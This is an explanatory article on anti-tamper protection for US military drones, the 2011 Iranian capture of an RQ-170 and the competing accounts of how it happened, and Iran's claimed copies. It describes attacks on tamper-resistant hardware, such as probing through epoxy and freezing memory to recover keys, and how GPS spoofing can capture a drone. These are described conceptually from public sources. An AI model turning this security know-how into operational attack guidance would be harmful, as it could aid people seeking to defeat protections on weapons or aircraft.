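# Anti-tamper protection and the capture of advanced US military drones

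## What a captured drone reveals, and how anti-tamper protection works

A military drone is an aircraft with nobody aboard. Operators on the ground steer it over a radio link, or its own software does. The United States flies drones over and alongside territory that hostile forces hold, and some come down there because of enemy fire, mechanical failure or loss of contact. The other side can then examine a design the United States wants to keep secret. In the best-known case, Iran captured a stealthy RQ-170 Sentinel nearly intact in December 2011.

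Anti-tamper protection is the Pentagon's main engineering response to the capture of its drones. It consists of measures that designers build into a weapon to deter or delay attempts by anyone who has it to study, copy or alter it. The Pentagon has had an anti-tamper policy since 1999, and the policy also covers missiles and weapons that the United States sells to allies.

The worry that an enemy will copy captured technology is nearly as old as air combat. In 1915 Anthony Fokker gave German aircraft a mechanism that let a machine gun fire through the spinning propeller. Soon afterwards a German pilot got lost in bad weather and ended up behind French lines with his aircraft, and the Allies copied the mechanism and improved it. Huber and Scott (1999) retold the episode for managers of weapon programs in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*. They complained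 that many of these managers ignored anti-tamper protection unless a written requirement forced them to address it.

### Three kinds of harm

A captor can use a weapon to design countermeasures against it, copy it, or repurpose all or part of it for the captor's own use. The Department of Defense directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) uses nearly the same division: countermeasure development, unintended technology transfer, and alteration of a system. Repurposing is slightly broader than alteration because it includes uses that don't alter the system, such as taking a radio key from a wreck and using it elsewhere.

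Losing a single weapon can help an enemy develop countermeasures against every weapon of that type. Huber and Scott open with an imagined war in which an uncrewed combat aircraft crashes, probably because of engine trouble, and survives in fairly good shape. Beside it lies a new air-to-air missile, apparently undamaged. The missile can overcome enemy jamming only because of certain algorithms in its processor. If enemy engineers can extract those algorithms, they can update their jammers to make every missile of that type less effective, even if they can't build such a missile themselves.

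To copy a captured weapon, the captor also needs factories, materials, and people who can work out manufacturing steps that a finished part does not show. Soviet engineers managed this quickly with the American AIM-9 missile of the 1950s, producing a near copy that NATO called the Atoll. More recently, the United States developed its LUCAS attack drone by reverse-engineering Iran's Shahed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026), and US forces used LUCAS against Iran in 2026. "We took them back to America, made them better, and fired them right back," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a briefing that Sandboxx covered in *US embraces shanzhai with copycat Iranian drone*. The Shahed is a cheap design, though, so the case is weak evidence of how fast anyone could copy a stealth aircraft.

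Repurposing can be the quickest way to exploit a captured drone. A drone and its base station may use cryptographic keys to prove their identities to each other, and someone who retrieves those keys could clone them or use them in other systems, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems. The drone may also reveal images, the operator's location, and the timestamps and coordinates that cameras attach to pictures, according to *Cyber security considerations for drone use* from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

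The parts of a drone differ in what they offer a captor:

| Part | For countermeasures | For copying | For repurposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe shape and radar-absorbing coatings | Measurements that help in tuning radars to find the type | Dimensions and material samples | Little, unless the aircraft can fly again |
| Cameras, radars and other sensors | What the drone can see, and so what to hide from it | Working components to imitate | Refitting to the captor's own aircraft |
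| Radios and keys | Frequencies and signal formats to jam | The design of a secure link | Posing as a friendly unit until the owner changes the keys |
| Software | Weak points in navigation, targeting or resistance to jamming | Years of development work | Running it, or a changed version, on other hardware |
| Stored data | What the owner watches, and from where | Little | Imagery and maps of direct use |

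### One flight computer, from crash to laboratory

Suppose a drone's flight computer survives a crash and reaches a state laboratory. It holds the software that flies the aircraft, the mission data and the radio keys. If the designers built in no protection, technicians can open the case, remove the memory chips and read them. Within days, at a rough guess, they would have a full copy of the software to study or rewrite.

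Encryption is the usual first obstacle. Designers store software and data in scrambled form, which is unreadable without the key, a secret number. The captor can try every possible key, but each extra bit of key length doubles the number of possibilities. Huber and Scott reprinted estimates of the time needed from a 1997 newspaper article: 35 hours for a 56-bit key, a year for 64 bits, 70,000 years for 80 bits, and 10<sup>19</sup> years for 128 bits. Computers are now much faster and can break the short keys far sooner, but even a machine a billion times faster than those assumed in 1997 would need ten billion years for the 128-bit key.

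A sensible laboratory would stop guessing the key and search the drone's computer for it. The computer has to decrypt its own software for the drone to fly, so a usable key was inside it during the flight and may still be there.

The captor has to reach one particular chip and keep it working. Protective coatings, either thin opaque layers on the semiconductor or a solid block of hard epoxy around the whole circuit, make it difficult to dissect the electronics without wrecking them. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who spent years with students attacking commercial security hardware, was unimpressed by epoxy alone. In the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020), he describes an attacker scraping it away with a knife and lowering a probe onto the chip, and writes that "it's just a matter of patience". With common ciphers, the attacker can recover the key by watching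 a single bit position during the computation.

A coating might lengthen an attack on a chip from days to weeks. Attempts to remove it can also ruin the chip, a serious risk for a laboratory that has only one flight computer. A laboratory with five could practice on four of them first.

Designers can also wire the block with sensors that detect intrusion. Early versions ran loops of fine wire through the epoxy, so that drilling or etching would break a wire and trip a circuit. Attackers learned to erode the block slowly by sandblasting and to bridge the wires as they came into view. In 2018 the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose a live, battery-powered chip under this kind of protection. IBM's 4758, a security processor that banks used in the early 2000s, had a better barrier. Its membrane held four overlapping zigzag conductors inside a chemically similar material,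 so that an intruder could hardly find the conductors, let alone connect to them. Anderson's group worked on the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware, but they found that the banking software on it would leak keys in response to a clever series of commands. A captor with a flight computer would surely try something similar.

When these devices detect tampering, they respond with zeroization, the deliberate erasure of keys, software or data. Designers keep the key in memory that loses its contents without power. In the simplest version, they run the power supply through switches on the lid, so opening the box cuts the power and erases the key. The software does not need to be wiped as well, because the encrypted copy is permanently unreadable without the key. Waiting for the battery to run out does not help the captor either, because that also erases the key.

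Below about −20 °C, however, this kind of memory keeps its contents for several seconds after losing power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen it keeps them for minutes. An attacker can freeze the device, cut through the barrier and move the memory chips to a test rig. Storing the same data for a long time also leaves traces in the memory. In one security module that had used the same keys for years, about 90 percent of the relevant bits reappeared at power-up, enough to reconstruct the keys. Better devices therefore have temperature alarms. Anderson describes some military devices that also keep the memory chip in a steel can with a thermite charge just large enough to destroy the chip without venting gas.

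It is hard to know from outside how long these protections delay someone who has captured a US weapon. US policy is to acknowledge that anti-tamper techniques exist but not disclose the details, because knowing which technique protects a part helps in defeating it. Based on the commercial record, a rough guess is days for an unprotected computer, weeks for one with coatings, and anywhere from months to never when an alarmed barrier and a zeroized key both work as intended. Huber and Scott recommend layering techniques because no single one is foolproof, and they warn that securing one way into a system does not protect the others.

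The anti-tamper layers protect only what is stored in the electronics. A captor can still study the shape of the wings and scrape samples of radar-absorbing coating off the wreck.

### Delay as the aim

*Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, says anti-tamper techniques "will not prevent exploitation" and are intended to delay or discourage it. GAO's follow-up audit, *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), again describes the purpose as helping to delay exploitation of weapons that the United States exports or loses in battle. The Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper* groups the Pentagon anti-tamper office's methods under "deter", "impede", "detect" and "respond", and explains "impede" as steps that delay exploitation. The office's mission statement, which the Air & Space Forces Association posted as *DoD Anti-Taper Executive Agent* (2024),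 goes further and promises to "stop" alteration and "prevent" countermeasures. Nothing in the public engineering record supports taking those two verbs literally.

Anti-tamper protection is worth its cost if it delays a captor until the secret has lost its value. Huber and Scott give the example of a custom processor that commercial chips will match within three to five years. Heavy protection makes little sense there, because the captor can soon buy something as good. Encryption that holds for a weapon's whole expected life is much better value. According to AcqNotes' *Anti Tamper*, a guide for acquisition staff, program managers should state in a weapon's protection plan how long anti-tamper is meant to hold off reverse engineering.

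How long anti-tamper protection must delay a captor depends on what the captor is after. An algorithm that defeats jamming may need protection for a decade, while a radio key needs it only until the owner issues a new one, which can happen within hours.

### With a crew aboard, and without

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E, a propeller aircraft full of eavesdropping equipment, about 70 miles from China's Hainan Island. The pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, landed the damaged plane at a Chinese air base on the island. China held the 24 people aboard for 11 days and later returned the aircraft in pieces. The fullest account of what survived is the Cryptologic Assessment Team's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2001), a leaked report that Navy and National Security Agency investigators wrote within months of the collision. The Intercept's *Snowden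 Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) draws on that report and on interviews with two of the crew.

The crew had about 40 minutes between collision and landing, and about 20 once Osborn had decided to land. Only one of them had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. There was no shredder, and the fire axe was blunt. They tore up paper by hand, stamped on laptops and bent them across a chair, but these methods don't reliably make data unrecoverable. They threw some keys, some codebooks and two laptops out of the emergency hatch. They smashed the screens and controls of the signals-collection equipment but left the tuners and signal processors, which were the most critical parts. Sixteen cryptographic keys, other codebooks and laptops, and a large computer for processing intercepts were still aboard when the plane landed.

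The crew could not destroy the secure voice and data devices, but they did clear their memory, which is zeroization by hand. Authorities at home replaced that day's keys within 15 hours. Another key, which 250,000 users around the world relied on to authenticate GPS data, took nearly two weeks to replace. Some of the exposure was avoidable, because the aircraft carried almost a month's worth of top-secret keying material that its mission did not require.

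The investigators rated the losses medium to low but cautioned that nobody had a complete inventory of what was aboard. They thought 40 minutes was ample and blamed the lack of training and tools. A separate Navy investigation, which reporters saw in censored form in 2003, found instead that the crew had very little time. It judged the compromise of undestroyed material "highly probable", found no fault with the crew and recommended regular drills, as CBS News reported in *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*.

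Two dozen people on the spot did only part of the job. A drone has nobody aboard to do even that, so a signal or a sensor has to start the erasure. *Case Studies in Risk for UAS*, a chapter in a university textbook on drones, suggests starting it either by remote command, once the operators know they have lost the aircraft, or automatically, when signals stop arriving.

Operators need a working link to send a command, and the link has often failed by the time they want to send it. The D-21B, an American spy drone of the 1960s, had a control link that stayed active for at most ten minutes of an operational mission, according to *Lockheed D-21 Tagboard*, a page on a reference site for military aircraft. The drone then followed a preset path, returned to international airspace, ejected its film and destroyed itself, according to The Museum of Flight's *Lockheed D-21B Drone*. On the first mission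 over China, in 1969, it reached its target area but kept flying straight, out of control, and crashed somewhere in Siberia, according to The EurAsian Times. The drone was designed to destroy itself at the end of a mission that went to plan, and by the time this one went wrong, no operator could intervene.

Erasing whenever the link drops has the opposite fault, because links drop often. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Michael Gilmore, reported in June 2011 that the data links of the Navy's MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, "would drop out unexpectedly" even in ideal conditions. In August 2010, controllers in Maryland had lost contact with a Fire Scout, which strayed into Washington's airspace and was nearly shot down before technicians recovered it, according to the drone-industry site UAS Vision. If losing contact had instantly erased the flight software, the Navy would have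 brought down its own aircraft near the capital. Designers can make the drone wait longer before erasing, or have it erase only what it does not need to fly, but either change leaves more for a captor to find.

An operator can trigger a self-destruct command by accident. On a Fire Scout deployment aboard the frigate Halyburton, an operator's headset cord touched the space bar, which a software fault had turned into an enter key, and started the self-destruct countdown. The procedure required several more steps, and the aircraft survived, Fox News reported in *Single Keystroke Nearly Self Destructs Unmanned Navy Copter*.

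Sensors that miss fewer intrusions raise more false alarms, a tradeoff that Anderson treats as basic to all alarms. Vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference can all cause false alarms, and a drone produces plenty of each. Temperature is the worst problem. Memory starts to hold its contents without power at about −20 °C, which makes a freezing attack possible. But an aircraft hold can reach −40 °C, and commercial security modules that erase themselves when frozen have arrived inoperable after a trip in one. Military equipment must tolerate −55 °C, so an alarm strict enough to catch the freezing attack would go off in conditions that the drone has to survive. Explosive charges also endanger the owner's mechanics, who must at some point open the lid.

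An impact sensor would at least catch a violent crash, but not every lost drone arrives violently. When a nearly intact RQ-170 turned up in Iranian hands, analysts asked why it had neither destroyed itself nor flown home after its controllers lost contact, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *How valuable is downed US drone to Iran?*

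## How Iran came to hold an RQ-170 in December 2011

The RQ-170 Sentinel is an unarmed, single-engine reconnaissance drone with no tail and a bat-wing shape that makes it hard for radar to detect. Lockheed Martin built perhaps 20 to 30 of them for the US Air Force, which did not confirm that the drone existed until December 2009, after photographs of one at Kandahar in Afghanistan had circulated. Analysts noticed that the landing-gear doors lacked the zigzag edges common on stealth aircraft, and that the wing did not shield the engine's exhaust. They guessed that the designers had left out the most sensitive technology because a single-engine aircraft was almost certain to be lost on a mission eventually. If they were right, this choice limited the damage from a capture.

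US officials told Martinez (2011, *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*) that the drone that came down in Iran was on a mission for the CIA. Shane and Sanger (2011, *Drone Crash in Iran Reveals Secret U.S. Surveillance Effort*) described the mission as part of an effort to collect intelligence on suspected Iranian nuclear sites.

### The loss and the announcement

Published dates for the loss of the RQ-170 range from late November to December 5. The best date is Tuesday, November 29, when the operators lost contact with the drone, according to Iran Times's summary of a Fox News report on the CIA's internal review. Iran announced the capture on Sunday, December 4, and many later accounts give that date for the crash.

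Some of the evidence fits poorly with a loss on Tuesday, November 29. On December 4 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ISAF (2011), said the drone might be one that operators had lost "late last week". Ynet's *Drone that crashed in Iran was on CIA mission* says Iran claimed a shoot-down on Thursday, December 1. But ISAF also placed the flight over western Afghanistan, which US sources soon contradicted, so ISAF's timing deserves little weight. Some time clearly passed between the loss and the announcement. Fox News reported that US officials knew immediately that the drone had come down in eastern Iran and at first believed Iran had not noticed. It is not publicly known whether Iranian forces took days to find it or found it quickly and kept quiet.

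In the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 8 December 2011 from the Permanent Representative* (2011), Iran's ambassador to the United Nations wrote, without giving a date, that the drone had flown 250 kilometers into the country, to the area north of Tabas. Other accounts place the capture near Kashmar, about 225 kilometers from the Afghan border.

The first Iranian reports conflicted. Some suggested that Iran had shot the drone down, while a military official said it had suffered only minor damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran says its military has U.S. drone in its possession* (2011). On December 5, Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said there was no sign of "hostile activity of any kind". He declined to name the type of aircraft and said the United States had not asked for it back, according to ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011).

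Iranian television showed the aircraft on December 8. It looked nearly intact, although banners with anti-American slogans hid its underside. US officials first suggested that it might be a model (Raddatz and Martinez, 2011, *Is U.S. Drone Shown on Iran TV Real?*), but an official later expressed "high confidence" that it was the missing RQ-170 (CBS News, *U.S. official*).

On December 12 President Obama confirmed that the United States had now asked for the drone back. "We'll see how the Iranians respond," he said, as quoted in a report that the blog Bokh Defence (2011) reposted. Iran's foreign minister said the request had come through the Swiss embassy, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Iran to pursue drone invasion in international courts*. The defense minister replied the next day that the aircraft was Iran's property.

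Within about a week, US officials stopped being vague about the drone's mission, its type and whether the one Iran displayed was real, but they never withdrew their claim that Iran had not brought it down.

### Plans to recover or destroy the wreck

Before Iran's announcement, US officials considered retrieving the drone, using either commandos based in Afghanistan or allied agents already inside Iran. They also considered destroying what remained of it, either by sneaking in a team to blow it up or with an airstrike. They rejected all of these options because Iran might discover the operation and treat it as an act of war, Fox News reported, citing The Wall Street Journal.

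A second official later confirmed to Fox News that the government had examined these plans. Former Vice President Dick Cheney publicly argued that Obama should have ordered an airstrike. A strike could have destroyed the airframe, including the shape and coatings that electronic anti-tamper measures do not protect, but it risked a war over a drone that Fox News priced at $6 million. After Obama ruled that out, only protections built into the aircraft could keep its secrets safe.

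### Malfunction

The photographs are good evidence against a shoot-down. The aviation analyst Bill Sweetman saw no burn marks or holes, only a dent along the leading edge, according to Kompas (2011). The outer wings had separated from the body, and he could not tell whether the landing had broken them off or the Iranians had removed them for transport. Some US officials later claimed that the drone had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled and painted it for the cameras.

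It is harder to explain how a drone that failed at high altitude reached the ground in such good condition. In one account, from an NBC report summarized by Ynet, the drone veered off course, flew deep into Iran and crashed when it ran out of fuel. If batteries kept the autopilot working, it could have kept the wings level as the drone glided down, and a landing on flat desert would have damaged mainly the belly. A senior military official told ABC News on December 5, before anyone outside Iran had seen the aircraft, that it might be largely intact "depending on the glide path".

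In *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone* (2011), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the drone's fail-safe mechanisms should have brought it home, and that a simple malfunction "doesn't make a whole lot of sense". His objection is fair if the engine failed or the radio broke, but it is weaker if the fault was in the flight computer or its sensors, because the same fault could disable the fail-safe.

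During the CIA's ten-week review, investigators came to believe that one of the drone's three major data streams had begun sending bad information to its operator in the United States, according to The Yeshiva World's *CIA Fears Drone Downed In Iran Failed To Dump Sensitive Data*, which carried the Fox News report. They asked whether the operator had then landed the aircraft by mistake. An unintended landing would explain the intact airframe better than a glide without fuel. But it is hard to reconcile with the original statement that the operators had lost control, since nobody can land a drone without a working link. Perhaps the operator ordered a descent because of false readings and lost contact afterwards.

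The investigators could not reproduce the malfunction, but a congressional official familiar with the review told Fox News that it was "a US technical problem" and that Iranian interference or jamming had played no part. General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, had earlier mentioned an investigation into a possible combination of pilot error and technical malfunction, according to SecurityWeek.

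Malfunction remains the best-supported explanation, but without an identified cause it falls well short of proof. Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, blamed a technical problem "without hesitation" on December 13, while the agencies investigating the loss were still looking for its exact cause, Zee News reported. US officials also had a motive to deny that Iran could hijack their drones. And false navigation signals could also produce the symptom that the congressional official described, data that were "not lining up". Still, the investigators had the drone's transmissions and the operators' records, which no outside analyst has seen.

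### Seizure of the control link

On the day of the announcement, Iranian television said a cyber warfare unit had "managed to take over controls of the drone" (quoted in emptywheel, 2011). To do this, the unit would have had to send commands that the drone accepted as coming from its owner. If the link used strong encryption, the unit would have had to steal the key or find a serious flaw in the design.

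In 2009, the US military discovered that militants in Iraq had used cheap software to download live video from American Predator drones. The video was unencrypted, and receiving it did not let them steer the aircraft. Schneier assumed that the separate command channel had fairly strong encryption and wrote that an Iranian takeover would mean "a serious security design failure". In the fall of 2011, a virus that recorded keystrokes infected a US drone command center, which prompted speculation, but no public evidence connects it to the RQ-170.

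Eleven days after the television report, an Iranian engineer undercut the claim by saying that Iran had landed the drone without having to crack its remote-control signals. The claim has the least evidence of the three explanations.

### How GPS spoofing works

The engineer said that Iran had used GPS spoofing, which means sending false satellite-navigation signals so that a receiver computes a wrong position. Each GPS satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of transmission. The receiver multiplies each signal's apparent travel time by the speed of light to get an apparent distance. For satellite *i* at position *s<sub>i</sub>*, that distance is

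*ρ<sub>i</sub>* = |*x* − *s<sub>i</sub>*| + *cb*

where *x* is the receiver's position, *b* is the error in its clock and *c* is the speed of light. With four or more satellites the receiver can solve for its three coordinates and the clock error. A spoofer picks a false position, works out the distances that a receiver there would measure, and transmits signals with matching delays. The genuine signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so the false ones need little power to drown them out.

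Civil GPS signals are easy to imitate because their format is public and nothing in them proves where they came from. At a July 2012 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, compared them to Monopoly money because they have a detailed structure but no protection against counterfeiting. Military signals use an encrypted code that an attacker cannot generate without the key. An attacker can still record the real signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, but that gives much less control over the position the receiver computes.

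According to an industry statement in the record of the same hearing, a Pentagon directive required every drone system newly acquired from October 2006 to have a receiver that authenticates the encrypted signals. The RQ-170 entered service around 2007. Nobody has said publicly whether the captured one had such a receiver.

Iran may have had a way around the encryption. Richard Langley, a GPS expert at the University of New Brunswick, said that military signals use two frequencies, L1 and L2, while most civil receivers use only L1. According to *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (Owano, 2011), if Iran jammed the encrypted code on both frequencies, the drone's receiver might fall back on the civil code, which Iran could forge. Other GPS experts thought this possible in theory but doubted that it had happened. The jamming is also delicate, because it has to block the encrypted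 code on L1 without blocking the forged civil signal on the same frequency. Above all, the method works only if the RQ-170's designers allowed the fallback, and whether they did is not public either.

### The engineer's account

In the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an anonymous engineer who said he was working on the captured drone's systems described how Iran took it. The newspaper's correspondent Scott Peterson wrote the article with an Iranian journalist who used a pen name. According to the engineer, Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, then fed it false GPS coordinates so that it landed in Iran instead of at its home base in Afghanistan. He said the two sites were at almost the same altitude, but an error of a few meters damaged the drone's belly, and the banners shown on television were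 there to hide the damage.

Iran had claimed a similar ability in September 2011, when a Revolutionary Guard general, Moharam Gholizadeh, told an Iranian news agency that Iran could send a GPS-guided missile to a destination of its choosing. So Iran did not invent the idea afterward to explain a lucky find. But the general's statement was only a claim, and it concerned missiles. The drone's damaged belly fits an unpowered glide as well as a spoofed landing. A senior US official called the engineer's story "ludicrous", according to Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?* (2011).

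David Cenciotti, an aviation journalist and former Italian Air Force officer, raised more useful objections in The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011). He questioned whether matching the altitude was enough. A drone whose navigation system places it at its home base will descend toward the height of the runway there. If the real ground is 50 meters higher, the drone will hit it before finishing its approach, and if the ground is 50 meters lower, the drone will try to touch down in midair. The drone will also follow the heading and usual approach path of its home runway, so Iran needed a site where that path was free of hills and buildings.

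The drone also had to attempt a landing. According to Cenciotti, its lost-link procedure, which it follows when it loses contact with its operators, was to circle until the link returned or the fuel ran out. A crew near the runway handles landings because commands sent by satellite arrive too late for the last seconds of flight. If Cenciotti is right, cutting the link would have left the drone circling. But he does not say how he knows the procedure for a secret aircraft, and Schneier assumed that it would fly home.

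Inertial navigation is another obstacle. An inertial system uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track movement from a known starting point, so it needs no outside signal to jam or forge. Some American engineers argued that the RQ-170, like the Predator, relied mainly on inertial navigation and used GPS as a secondary aid.

A rough calculation shows how difficult spoofing would have been. Kandahar, the most likely home base, is about 800 kilometers from Kashmar, so the drone's computed position had to be wrong by that much when it landed. If the spoofer increased the error by 50 meters per second, which could pass for a very strong wind, reaching 800 kilometers would take almost four and a half hours. Iran would have to track a stealth aircraft and keep transmitting to it throughout. Iran could instead have jammed GPS completely and then sent the receiver signals for a new position. But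 the computed position would then appear to jump by hundreds of kilometers, while a good inertial system drifts by only a few kilometers over several hours.

Cenciotti suspected a less precise attack. In The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011), he proposed that jamming broke the drone's link, that false signals may then have pulled the circling aircraft off course, and that it came down when its fuel ran out. Iran had reportedly bought the Avtobaza, a truck-mounted Russian electronic-warfare system. Stephen Trimble, an analyst at Flight Global, told Fox News that it was "the perfect tool" for targeting a drone's communications link, but also that the drone might have run out of fuel without Iranian involvement. Cenciotti argued that Iran must have been involved because it knew where to find the aircraft. This argument is weak, since Iranian forces had up to five days to come across a large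 object on their own territory.

The engineer's full account is true only if Iran jammed the link, the receiver accepted civil signals, the inertial system did not reject the false position, and the lost-link procedure ended in an automatic landing. This is possible but unlikely. It is more plausible that jamming contributed to an otherwise accidental crash, although no public evidence shows that it did.

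### The Texas experiment

The RQ-170 case led Humphreys and his students to ask how hard it would be to capture a drone that relied on civil GPS. They tested this at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on June 19, 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the method and results.

The team targeted the university's own Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone of a kind police use, about five feet long and weighing about ten pounds. They left it in its standard configuration. Its navigation software combined a civil GPS receiver with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors. The team put the spoofer on a hilltop 620 meters away and commanded the drone to hover at 50 to 60 feet.

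The spoofer received the real satellite signals and generated copies, timed to match the real ones to within a few meters at the drone's antenna. At first the copies were too weak to affect the receiver. The team then raised their power until the receiver tracked the copies instead, and gradually shifted their timing. They counted a receiver as fully captured once each false signal was either two microseconds (about 600 meters) away from the real one or ten times as powerful.

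To bring the drone down, the team made it falsely register a climb. Its flight controller compensated by diving, and a safety pilot took over about ten feet above the ground. In this and other tests, the team showed short-term control in all three dimensions.

The Hornet Mini's other sensors did not prevent the dive. The drone took its height from the altimeter and ignored GPS height, but its software used vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, and the false speed was enough to cause the dive. The receiver also had a standard check that discards any satellite signal that disagrees with the rest, but this did not help because the spoofer's signals all agreed with one another. This weakens one argument against the Iranian engineer, because an inertial system protects a drone only if the software compares it with GPS and acts on suspicious differences. Humphreys estimated that a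 spoofer might avoid detection with a false acceleration of 0.5 meters per second squared on a small drone with poor inertial sensors, but only about 0.1 on a larger aircraft with better ones.

Even so, the experiment was very different from what Iran claimed to have done. The Hornet Mini used unencrypted signals and hovered at a known position close to the spoofer. The team needed to know the drone's true location to within meters in real time. They found it easy to make a drone crash but very difficult to control one finely, because the spoofer's operator has to predict how the autopilot will react and where it is programmed to go. They never landed a drone at a false home.

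Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) extended this work in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* with a method for steering a moving drone, based on a simplified model of how drones fly. Researchers now distinguish overt spoofing attacks from covert ones, in which the attacker tries not to trigger the receiver's alarms. According to *Drones in Distress* (2019), a covert attacker must track the target accurately and carefully choose the power and frequency of each signal. Tracking might well be the hardest part when the target is a stealth aircraft.

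None of this work shows that anyone can spoof a military receiver that accepts only encrypted signals. Shepard and colleagues called Iran's claims "highly questionable", and Humphreys told Congress that military drones did not face the same risk, Fox News reported. Taylor's *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) describes a recent surge in spoofing attacks on aircraft, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) records interference with US border-patrol drones near Mexico. These incidents better support the claim that Iran could confuse a drone than the claim that it could land one.

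### Did anything erase itself?

The RQ-170 showed no visible sign of having blown itself up. The engineer said the Revolutionary Guards who reached it knew that it might carry a self-destruct device but "were so excited they could not stay away". The government has not said whether the drone carried one.

According to Iran Times' summary of the Fox News report, US drones are programmed to erase their data when they malfunction, but the fault that brought the RQ-170 down might have prevented this. If the flight computer processes bad data as valid, it does not register a malfunction and so does not trigger the erasure. Forged GPS signals would have the same effect if they caused the computer to register a normal landing at the drone's home base.

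In April 2012 General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace forces, gave details of the drone's history as evidence that its data had survived. He said that it had gone to Kandahar on November 18, 2010, had flown from Afghanistan with problems that US experts could not fix, and had gone to Los Angeles that December for sensor tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012) reports his argument that Iran could not have learned this without access to the drone's software and hardware. The Pentagon declined to comment. The article also cites an Iranian news agency's claim that Iran was already building a copy.

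If Hajizadeh's account of the drone's history is accurate, some maintenance records probably survived on the drone, though Iran could also have got the information from a spy or from paperwork. Designers may have protected maintenance logs less heavily than encryption keys or flight software because the logs are less sensitive. His account also somewhat supports the American explanation that the drone malfunctioned, since a drone with persistent unexplained faults could plausibly malfunction a year later.

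In February 2013 Iran released video that it said came from the drone's memory, including footage of a landing at Kandahar. If the video is genuine, the erasure failed for at least some of the stored imagery. The video would not show whether the radio keys and flight software survived in readable form, which matters more for countermeasures and repurposing. The CIA's investigators could not determine this from the United States, because the only complete evidence was in the aircraft, which Iran refused to return.

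## What Iran learned from and copied from captured drones

Iran soon claimed to have recovered much more from the RQ-170 than its maintenance history. In April 2012 General Hajizadeh told state television that Iranian experts were "fully dominant over sections and programs of this plane". He said the decoded data proved that the drone had watched Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, according to Wynne, in *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?* The bin Laden detail is poor evidence that Iran decoded the data, because American newspapers had already reported in May 2011 that stealth drones watched the compound. Hajizadeh said again in February 2013 that Iran had been able to "definitively access the data", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran airs footage allegedly from captured US drone*.

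Wynne asked two American analysts whether Iran could copy the aircraft. Michael Elleman of the International Institute for Strategic Studies compared it to working out a recipe from a piece of cake. Iranian engineers could measure and copy the shape, he said, and could probably identify the ingredients of the radar-absorbing coating, but not the manufacturing process, which matters as much because it determines how the material is aligned inside. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org thought the airframe would take only months. He expected the stealth, sensors and computers to take far longer, joking that Iran would still be working on them when the Hidden Imam returned, which in Shia belief happens near the end of the world.

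### From exhibit to aircraft

On May 11, 2014, the Revolutionary Guards showed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, what they called a copy of the RQ-170, next to the original. Iran Times (2014) found the claim reasonable judging by the exterior, but nobody could check the electronics, and the Guards did not mention the coating. USNI News' *Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake* cites industry sources who called it a cheap mock-up. A source familiar with the RQ-170 quoted by Fox News pointed to the landing gear and tires, which looked exactly like the original's. That match suggests the copy was built for exhibition, because engineers who wanted a working aircraft would have used whatever parts they had, perhaps from Iran's old American F-5 fighters.

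Iran announced the first flight of its copy of the RQ-170 on November 10, 2014. Hajizadeh promised that at least four of the drones would be in service by the following March, according to Carey (2014), in *Iran Claims First Flight of Reverse Engineered RQ-170 Drone*. According to The Aviationist (2014), the footage of the drone in flight looked genuine, but the drone shown landing handled like a small radio-controlled model. In The National Interest's *Did Iran Just Create a Stealth Drone from Captured American Tech?*, an aerospace engineer who knew the RQ-170 guessed that the drone was a one-fifth scale model. It rocked from side to side at a rate that suggested a small aircraft, and a light helicopter kept up with it at 80 to 90 knots.

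Part of this disagreement may come from a wrong figure for the RQ-170's wingspan. The National Interest estimated that even a two-thirds copy would have a wingspan of about 40 feet, and a 2017 US Army manual lists the RQ-170's as 65 feet 7 inches. But The War Zone's *Satellite Image Of RQ-170 Taxiing By MQ-9 Gives Best Size Estimate Yet* presents a January 2020 photograph that shows an RQ-170 near an MQ-9 Reaper, whose wingspan is known to be 66 feet, and the RQ-170 is much smaller. A better estimate is about 38 feet, which video from the ground supports, according to The Aviationist's *A Rare Look at the Secretive RQ-170 Operations* (2026). One-fifth of 66 feet is about 13 feet, and 40 percent of 38 feet is about 15 feet. So the engineer's "toy" may have been close in size to a real drone that Iran later showed, unless the engineer already knew the RQ-170's true dimensions.

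Pentagon spokesman Colonel Steve Warren said of Iran's replica drone, "There is no way it matches American technology", RFE/RL reported. He was probably right, but *Pentagon Downplays Iranian Replica Drone After First Flight*, a Reuters report in the Washington Free Beacon, pointed out that he gave no evidence.

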